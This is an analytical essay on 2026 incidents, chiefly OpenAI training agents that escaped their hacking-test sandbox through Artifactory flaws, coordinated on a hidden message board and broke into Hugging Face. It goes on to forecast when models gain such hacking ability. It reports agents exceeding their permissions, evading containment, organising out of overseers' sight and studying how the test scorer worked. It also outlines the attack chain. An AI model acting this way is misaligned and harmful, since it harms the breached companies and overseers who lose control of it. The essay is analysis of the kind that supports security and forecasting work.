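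The new Artifactory flaws are better evidence of ability, because the agents had to find them as well as exploit them. But the flaws were errors in the program's rules, such as accepting a token (a digital pass) with an invalid signature, so the agents didn't have to corrupt memory or get past the defences that stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the reasoning of the agent that found the administrator flaw. The agent had assumed that its ordinary account lacked administrator rights, and it expressed astonishment on discovering that the account had them.

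JFrog published 43 Artifactory vulnerabilities between July 27 and August 28, 2026. It had published nine from the start of 2024 until July 27, 2026. Six of the 43 are request-forgery flaws in different parts of the product. These flaws help explain how the agents found a second way out so soon after OpenAI closed the first. They also suggest that Artifactory had received much less scrutiny than a browser or an operating system kernel, although AI may have found some flaws that human reviewers would have missed.

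Hugging Face's flaws were in its own service, so they don't belong on JFrog's list. The agents found two ways to read data they shouldn't have seen and one way to run code, then built a tool to control the affected servers remotely. Finding these flaws in an unfamiliar system, within a day or so of getting usable logins, is probably the most impressive part of the incident. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later reproduced the attack that ran code on the servers, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Reproducing the attack is evidence that the agent is skilled at exploiting flaws, but much weaker evidence that it could have found this one.

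The takeover of the virtual machine is harder to grade because OpenAI doesn't name the weakness the agents used. Two agents managed it separately on the same day, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Full control inside the virtual machine is different from breaking through the hypervisor to the computer underneath, which the agents never had to do because they got online through the network.

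### The CVSS scores of the Artifactory flaws

OpenAI gives a CVE number for only one of the Artifactory flaws, the one in the cache. Two others match JFrog's descriptions closely enough to identify with some confidence, but several CVEs could be the request-forgery flaws that let the agents out. The scores below come from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026), SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* and three entries from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute: *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) and *CVE-2026-66014* (2026).

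| CVE | Weakness | CVSS score | Connection to the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 | Faulty signature check | 8.8 | Matches the administrator access of June 26 |
| CVE-2026-65617 | Unsafe deserialisation | "High", which means 7.0 to 8.9 | Matches the attack on Artifactory of July 13 |
| CVE-2026-66384 | Writing outside the image cache | 5.3 | Named by OpenAI, but no part in the break-in |
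| CVE-2026-65618 | Request forgery | 6.5 | Same type as the way out |
| CVE-2026-65925 | Request forgery | 6.5 | Same type as the way out |
| CVE-2026-66014 | Faulty authentication | 8.8 | No clear match |

The flaw that let the agents out of the sandbox may therefore have had only a medium score. For example, a flaw scores 6.5 if anyone with an ordinary account can easily use it over a network to read a lot of data, but not to change anything or disrupt the system. The score doesn't account for the agents gaining a connection to everyone else's systems. The signature flaw scores 8.8 because it gives an attacker complete control of Artifactory, but OpenAI had blocked that route before the attack on Hugging Face began.

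The cache flaw also shows the limits of EPSS. SOCRadar lists the flaw's estimated chance of exploitation as 1%, but the US government added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on August 27, the day after OpenAI published its technical report.

None of the entries lists a setting that must be switched on for its flaw to be exploited, though two mention unspecified conditions. But ToolsLib (2026) cites JFrog's release notes, which warn that several of the flaws combined could allow a critical attack if anonymous access is enabled. This setting, which lets people use Artifactory without logging in, is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for systems in real use.

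Anonymous access was probably enabled on OpenAI's rebuilt server. Agents obtained anonymous access tokens from it on July 9, but the tokens alone are weak evidence, because JFrog later fixed a flaw that let Artifactory issue them even with anonymous access disabled. Better evidence is that on July 19 other agents could read parts of the server's cache without logging in.

The signature flaw scores 8.8 because an attacker needs an ordinary account. Under the same formula, a similar flaw open to anyone would score 9.8 if nothing else changed. The account requirement mattered little to the agents at first, since OpenAI had given them an account. It became important after the rebuild, when they no longer had the shared login.

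### How much effort it took

On July 8, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, then at most about 6% used the board and at most about 3.5% joined the attack.

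The 700 attackers relied on shared discoveries. One agent found the logins and posted them, and others reproduced the first attack on Hugging Face's servers after somebody had shown that it worked. The board let every agent use each rare success. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, the formula for repeated attempts gives a probability of about 86% that at least one of 20,000 independent agents will find it.

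Because the agents coordinated, their attempt budget is hard to compare with a lone agent's. In the Anthropic incident described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a single run. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions, about 25 for each OpenAI agent that took part, but that count leaves out what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems, including failed experiments and reading one another's messages.

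The 18 days between the failed and successful attempts in May also don't measure how much work the agents needed to succeed. Both attempts were part of a huge programme of training, and nobody knows how many agents attacked Artifactory between them, or for how long. The relevant work could have taken a few hours or many thousands. The agents also had notes from earlier attempts, and the models were still changing as their training continued. The figure therefore isn't comparable to the 22 days that RAND's exploit developers typically needed to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

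JFrog gives a much larger measure of effort, 3 million GPU hours for the whole chain of events. (A GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models.) The figure appears in an update to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), written after OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, about 200 times the $30,000 of labour implied by RAND's figures for finding and building one exploit. JFrog doesn't explain what it counted, and OpenAI's technical report has no such figure. Most of those hours may have gone on ordinary training and the agents' assigned tasks.

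Training gave the agents another advantage. During part of the research model's training, agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more as one training run went on, and that some were rewarded for it. By July, the model had in effect practised on the kind of server that stood between it and the internet. Its escape is therefore weaker evidence that it could have left an unfamiliar sandbox as quickly, although its attack on Hugging Face shows that it could also break into systems it hadn't trained on.

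Wijk and colleagues think agents working alone probably couldn't have reached some of the milestones the group reached while trying to cheat the test. They add that the milestones' difficulty is hard to judge without further experiments or a closer investigation, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. The same caution applies to the break-in. OpenAI could learn more by rebuilding the July sandbox with the same flaws and using it to test single agents, groups without a message board, and a model that had never trained with Artifactory.

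### A leap in ability or poor security

OpenAI calls what the agents did a "critical shift in the security landscape" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first significant autonomous hack by AI. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot. JFrog describes AI models as "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines".

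OpenAI and JFrog both have reasons to emphasise the agents' ability. If the attack was unprecedented, OpenAI's failure to contain it looks more excusable, and OpenAI also sells models for security work. JFrog made the flawed program, so it benefits if people believe only an extraordinary attacker could have found the flaws. Its article also says that JFrog immediately protects customers who pay it to run Artifactory, in contrast to those who run it themselves.

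JFrog praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That must refer to a late stage of the incident, because agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since May 26. But OpenAI also had something to lose by publishing its account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was still pausing some of its model work in late August and had delayed the release of its Astra model.

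OpenAI's own report contains nearly all the evidence needed to blame poor security. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in May. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents that were scanning the network and using Artifactory to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It resumed hacking tests two days later, before the security incident responders understood what the message board was for.

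OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. In one respect, poor security is the less alarming explanation for the company, because it can promise to fix its servers and procedures.

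Going through the links one at a time gives each explanation some support.

| Link | Evidence of ability | Evidence of poor security |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | Agents found a new method when OpenAI removed the shared login | Separate sandboxes could write to the same server |
| Internet access | Agents found and used new flaws before and after the rebuild | One program stood between the agents and the internet |
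| Entry to Hugging Face | Agents found new flaws in an unfamiliar service | Users had left working logins in public |
| Spread through Hugging Face | Agents took less than 13 hours | Credentials on one server opened the way to many systems |
| Kernel attack of July 19 | Agents adapted published code | The machine still had a publicly known flaw |

Gaining internet access is the hardest step to explain by poor security alone. OpenAI had patched or blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents found another that even Artifactory's maker did not know about. A better-designed network would have had a second barrier behind Artifactory, but the agents would still have shown that they could defeat the first.

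The spread through Hugging Face is weaker evidence of exceptional skill. The agents found credentials on a compromised server that led to administrator access elsewhere, an approach human attackers have long used. OpenAI writes that the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments", but a well-hardened system would limit what an intruder could do from one compromised server. The agents' speed is more unusual, as is the fact that hundreds of them organised the work without a person directing them.

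An event in May complicates the claim that the break-in required new flaws. Some agents in training were allowed to browse the web through a different OpenAI service. They found exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to create repositories, without attacking Artifactory first. The agents in July needed an Artifactory flaw because their sandboxes didn't let them browse the web, but an agent with an ordinary internet connection could have gone directly to Hugging Face.

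Poor security mostly explains why the attack lasted so long and went so far. OpenAI could have prevented it, even with the same models, by stopping the tests on June 27 or by keeping them stopped after July 5. But the missed alerts don't reduce the ability that the agents demonstrated. As a group, with a very large number of attempts, they could at least find new flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's service.

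After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In early experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and tools that OpenAI gives its customers' coding agents. As with the sandbox rules that O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested, such a drop would mostly mean that the model was less willing to attack, not that it was worse at hacking.

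### The Trail of Bits case

In OpenAI's account of the July incident, its agents took control of a virtual machine from the inside and then bypassed the barrier through a server that the machine was allowed to contact. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of breach, in which an agent escaped a virtual machine by exploiting three new flaws and one that already had a patch. Nothing in OpenAI's account required such an escape.

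Escaping the virtual machine is probably harder than exploiting Artifactory, because the virtual machine's makers designed it to hold hostile programs, while Artifactory is mainly for storing packages. An agent that needs three new flaws to work together also has to find each one and work out how to combine them. Tripling RAND's usual range of three weeks to four months per new flaw gives a human equivalent of about two months to a year, not counting the time to combine them. That is a rough guess, since flaws in the same product may be much quicker to find after the first.

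The patched flaw should count for less than the other three. If the chain depended on it, an up-to-date system would have stopped the agent, whatever it had achieved with the others.

The two cases are also evidence of different abilities, and an agent could have one without the other. Finding three new flaws in a virtual machine would be strong evidence of technical depth, provided that people didn't point the agent towards them. The Hugging Face attack involved shallower flaws, but the agents chose their own target, kept going for days and worked through the defences of two companies. To compare how much skill each case required, a forecaster would also need to count the failed attempts behind it, going back at least to the spreadsheet task on May 8 for the OpenAI agents.

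## What each kind of breach implies for a forecast

A breach should change a forecast of AI ability only if the agent did something that earlier tests hadn't shown models could do. The table compares the four cases on facts that help determine this.

| | SandboxEscapeBench | Irregular's open networks | ExploitGym | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of weakness | Open settings and public CVEs, all planted | Internet access left open by mistake | Known flaws in real programs | New flaws, exposed logins and stolen credentials |
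| Instructions to the agent | Escape, with no hint about how | Attack a fictional target, with (supposedly) no internet access | Exploit one specified flaw | Exploit one specified flaw and use no other route |
| Already public | Every weakness, with attack code | The basic techniques it used on real companies | The flaws, but often no complete exploit | The logins, but not the flaws in Artifactory or Hugging Face |
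| Human time | A few minutes to 2 hours (estimate) | No estimate, but getting online took little or no skill | No estimate by task, but RAND's median for building an exploit is 22 days | No estimate, but RAND's figures suggest 3 weeks to 4 months per new flaw |
| Attempt budget | 5 runs per task | 6 harmful runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed | One two-hour run per task | About 700 attackers, out of tens of thousands of agents launched |
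| Addition to earlier evidence | The best models can use most known container weaknesses | Almost nothing about skill, but a lot about willingness | Models can build exploits, though standard defences stop most of them | Groups of agents can find new flaws and combine them against live systems |

The incidents on Irregular's networks should change a forecast of hacking ability the least. By the time Anthropic disclosed them in July 2026, the best models could already exploit SandboxEscapeBench's misconfigurations nearly every time.

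The Hugging Face breach adds the most to a forecast, but AI agents had found new flaws before. Marchand and colleagues mention an agent that found a zero-day in the database program SQLite in 2024, and agents that found 34 zero-days during work on the CyberGym benchmark. The agents in the July breach went further by combining new flaws into a route through two companies' systems. Nobody had asked them to do this or prepared those systems for them to attack.

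### New flaws that are easy and old flaws that are hard

A forecaster might take "zero-day" to mean difficult and "known flaw" to mean easy. The 2026 cases include examples of all four combinations.

| | Easier to exploit | Harder to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Public flaw | The kernel flaw of July 19, for which OpenAI's agents downloaded attack code and adapted it | ExploitGym's kernel flaws with defences on, of which GPT-5.5 solved 8 out of 193 and Mythos Preview 3 |
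| New flaw | Artifactory's signature flaw, where the program accepted a digital pass with an invalid signature | The virtual machine escape that Trail of Bits reported, which used three new flaws and a patched one |

Finding a new flaw is better evidence of skill when capable people have already searched the software hard. In the odds example at the start, a new flaw raised the forecaster's probability from 20% to 88%, because a model without the skill had only a 1% chance of getting out. Suppose instead that the flaw is in a little-examined package server, where a model with the skill would find one 90% of the time and a model without it 40% of the time (these numbers are also invented). The forecaster's probability would then rise from 20% to only 36%.

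### From human time to a date

To say when models will be able to do something, forecasters often start from how long it takes a skilled person. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted, then estimates the human time at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can work out when they will reach a given task:

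months to wait = doubling time × log₂(human time for the task ÷ current horizon)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) puts the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software.

RAND's median time to build an exploit is 22 days, or 176 hours at eight hours a day. That is 6.5 times the current horizon, or 2.7 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a public model would succeed half the time at building the median exploit about 10 months from now, around September 2027. The table applies the formula to RAND's other figures.

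| Work | Hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building RAND's quickest exploit, 1 day | 8 | none needed | May 2026 |
| Building the median exploit, 22 days | 176 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Finding a flaw and building the exploit, 37 working days | 296 | 3.5 | December 2027 |
| One exploit delivered by a professional team, 65 working days | 520 | 4.3 | March 2028 |

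RAND counted calendar days. If the developers took weekends off, they worked only about 126 hours in those 22 days, and the wait falls to eight months.

The choice of doubling time matters more. Marchand and colleagues cite research published in 2025 that put it at about seven months. At that rate, the wait for the median exploit would be 19 months instead of 10. If progress sped up again and the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the wait would be five months.

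### How solid the horizons are

The 27-hour horizon is approximate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error of that size in the 27-hour horizon would move the date for the median exploit by about four months either way.

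METR's original method also uses only successful human attempts. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the date a month or two earlier. But RAND's figures leave out failures too, so correcting both would cancel at least part of the change.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. Early in 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, but by March thought this much too conservative. In November, METR estimated 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, fairly close to the January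 prediction.

The formula also treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails for short tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the tasks in SandboxEscapeBench's first two levels fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, which may be why the strongest models did equally well on both levels. The step from 27 hours to 176 is well above that range, so forecasters have less reason to worry about this problem there.

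Progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do poorly where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models are better suited to most hacking, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and developers can train models on tasks that a computer can check. Deciding which program to search, and when to give up on it, takes more judgment.

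### Time horizons for hacking

There are far fewer figures for hacking than for software. The most useful is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, so its horizon for this kind of work was probably somewhat under 20 hours.

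We can narrow this down roughly by assuming that the odds of success halve each time the task takes a human twice as long. Three successes and seven failures give odds of 0.43, so the agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human about 9 hours. Extrapolating METR's trend back from November gives about 7 hours for April. The agreement is encouraging, but the 9-hour estimate rests on ten attempts at a single cyber range with no defenders on the network.

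SandboxEscapeBench fits the trend less well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, but in the benchmark's first results it never escaped on the level-5 tasks, which experts thought would take a professional one to two hours. The token limit may have held it back. Even so, an hour of work on the Linux kernel was evidently harder for that model than an hour of ordinary programming. The experts' estimates also assumed a professional who already knew about container escapes and who may have spent years learning the skills that make the work quick.

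Cyber ability has also risen in jumps. AISI describes the gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest since it began testing in 2023. A smooth curve fitted to software tasks can easily misdate such a jump by several months.

### Why agents used new flaws a year early

METR's trend suggests that a public model should be able to find a typical new flaw and build an exploit for it around December 2027. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a new flaw in May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July. Extending the trend back to early July gives a time horizon of about 11.5 hours, a fifteenth of the time needed to build the median exploit alone.

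Part of the answer is that the forecast date is for a 50% success rate on a single attempt, and a group of agents can succeed with a much lower rate per attempt because only one attempt has to work. If the odds of success halve each time the human time for a task doubles, a model with an 11.5-hour horizon completes a 176-hour task about 6% of the time, and 50 independent tries have a 96% chance of at least one success. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, the chance per try is 0.4%, and 700 independent tries have a 95% chance of at least one success.

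These agents also did better than independent attempts because they shared what they learned and divided up the work. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation for Redwood Research, reports that more than 50 agents joined the July message board within hours of its first message. Some ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the test's scorer worked. One agent handed its project to another with the same task and a larger budget.

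A success rate of 6% could also mean that the model always succeeds on 6% of flaws and never on the rest, which would be closer to the pattern in SandboxEscapeBench's early results. In that case, 700 agents attacking the same hard flaw would do no better than a single agent.

But the agents could choose which flaw to attack. If the model had a 6% chance of being able to exploit each of Artifactory's 43 later-published flaws, it had a 93% chance of being able to exploit at least one. An agent with this choice needs only the easiest flaw available, so RAND's median is the wrong benchmark for it. The quickest exploit in RAND's data took a day, and the trend passes eight hours in May 2026, when the agents first got out. By that measure the breach no longer looks a year early, though the exact match is partly luck.

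Differences between the models and tasks probably contributed too. METR's 27-hour figure is for public models, whereas an unreleased research model did most of the work in the breach. A four-month lead over the public models would account for about one doubling. The research model had also trained with the same kind of server it escaped through, an advantage that models don't have on METR's tasks.

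Of these explanations, easier flaws has the most direct evidence, since JFrog's list is long and the errors were simple. Because many agents shared their findings, one of them was likely to come across a flaw. The effect of a different mix of tasks is harder to assess, and SandboxEscapeBench suggests that it could as easily have delayed the breach as hastened it.

The Trail of Bits case fits the trend less well. By RAND's figures, three new flaws in a virtual machine would take a person at least two months, or about 340 hours of work. The trend doesn't reach tasks of that length until December 2027, but the report came out in August 2026. Easy flaws are a less likely explanation here because the software was built to contain hostile programs, though the agent may have had many attempts or human guidance. A forecaster should therefore use the trend to estimate when such work becomes routine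 for a single agent, and expect the first cases well before then.

### When open-weight models catch up

All the leading models in these cases are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives a rough idea of when an ability will spread beyond the developers' control.

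*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, for the research group Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Adding that lag to the date of each closed-model result gives the following dates for open-weight models.

| Ability | Evidence from closed models | Open-weight equivalent |
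|---|---|---|
| Escaping through common open settings | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May to June 2026 |
| Escaping through most published container flaws | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | October to November 2026 |
| Finding and combining new flaws, as at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | January to February 2027 |

The first two dates have passed, and other evidence broadly supports them. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes hadn't yet reached users, so even people who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart add in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the model did this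 autonomously in a controlled test. The model had the fixes to work from, which ExploitGym withholds, so the result is evidence of skill at building exploits, not at finding flaws.

The third date is much less certain, partly because it assumes that the lag stays the same. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for models released in mid-2026, but it warns that open-weight developers may not match the jumps from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

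A single lag may not fit every skill either. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the long ranges, which are more like the Hugging Face attack. The lag in overall ability is shorter still. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3. Adding 93 days to the date of the July breach would give a date in October 2026, but Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to hacking because Raschka's covers overall ability.

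The starting date is also doubtful. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed models that outsiders can test, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never publicly released. If the first public model that could lead such an attack was GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the estimate moves to March or April 2027.

Money is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Seven hundred such runs would cost around $32,000 with GLM-5.2 and $830 with the weaker DeepSeek model. These dates are for ability only, and the number of breaches that follow will depend on what people ask the models to do, how readily the models attempt them and how well operators protect their systems.

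### Company safety thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list abilities serious enough to require stronger safeguards, and some of these thresholds refer to particular kinds of flaw. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

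This wording treats newness and difficulty separately, since a zero-day counts towards Critical only if the system is hardened. The incidents on Irregular's networks meet neither High nor Critical, because the models used basic techniques on poorly protected sites. ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so a high score there doesn't show that a model can find vulnerabilities, only exploit them. The Hugging Face agents did both against real systems, which fits the description of High.

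Whether those agents reached Critical is debatable. The new flaws they found were in one package server and one online service, far short of "many" critical systems. They came closer to the alternative test, an attack on hardened targets, and met or nearly met it if Hugging Face's systems were as hardened as OpenAI says, which is doubtful. The framework also rates a model, and hundreds of cooperating agents may achieve things that one agent running the same model can't. OpenAI did rate a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical when releasing it to approved defenders in November.

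A breach can't show whether a model has met some other thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one from Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model meets it when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Even a very difficult sandbox escape would provide little evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

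### What changed forecasters' minds

Published reactions to the Hugging Face breach differ on how surprising it was. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that Epoch AI already expected frontier models to be capable of this kind of attack, based on expert assessments and cyber benchmarks. Barry wrote this after the breach, but there was earlier evidence for that expectation. Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in April, and the first ExploitGym results came out in May.

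Cotra helped to investigate the breach and, in an August post on Planned Obsolescence, lists five beliefs from before the investigation that turned out to be wrong. The first was about the scale of the attack. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had organised it together, but Cotra had assumed that a few agents had got out separately, or that one agent had started several others.

The two reactions are compatible because benchmarks had tested whether one agent could find its way through a network or exploit a flaw, but not whether hundreds of agents would organise themselves without permission. A forecaster who had followed the benchmarks could reasonably have revised their views on hacking skill only a little, and their views on how agents behave in large groups a good deal.

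Larger updates followed in November, prompted by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Cotra, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra calls this the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, "much bigger" than the Hugging Face attack. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports updating strongly towards AI soon automating AI research completely, and more moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

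Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for these updates. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Cotra works for METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Still, it makes sense that a year of measurements would move a forecast of general progress more than one break-in would. With a breach, it is unclear how many attempts the agent was allowed, and the evidence is mostly about hacking.

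### The objection that only harm matters

Someone responsible for security might find this grading irrelevant. The company whose data Claude Opus 4.7 read was no better off for the attack being easy. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most contest puzzles because criminals want easy money. As of September, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and thought attackers were doing well enough with years-old flaws.

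To estimate the expected damage from each kind of breach, multiply the number of runs by the chance of a breach in each run and the average damage per breach. Suppose that in 100,000 runs, an agent escapes 100 times through an open setting, doing $10,000 of damage each time, and once through a new flaw, doing $100,000 of damage. The open settings cost $1 million in total and the new flaw costs $100,000, so the operator should fix the settings first.

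A forecaster also needs to know the difficulty of a breach. In the same example, once the operator has fixed the settings, the $1 million of expected damage disappears, however capable the models are. The $100,000 remains, because nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about. If better models make breaches through unknown flaws ten times as common, the expected damage rises to $1 million again, and checking the settings won't reduce it. The operator would need further barriers that still hold when one fails, such as a second layer of isolation or a network that blocks all outside traffic.

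The balance between easy and difficult attacks may already be shifting. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of October, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Disclosures aren't attacks, and many let defenders fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. But they also give defenders far more to patch, and open-weight models can already turn some published fixes into exploits for about $1,000.
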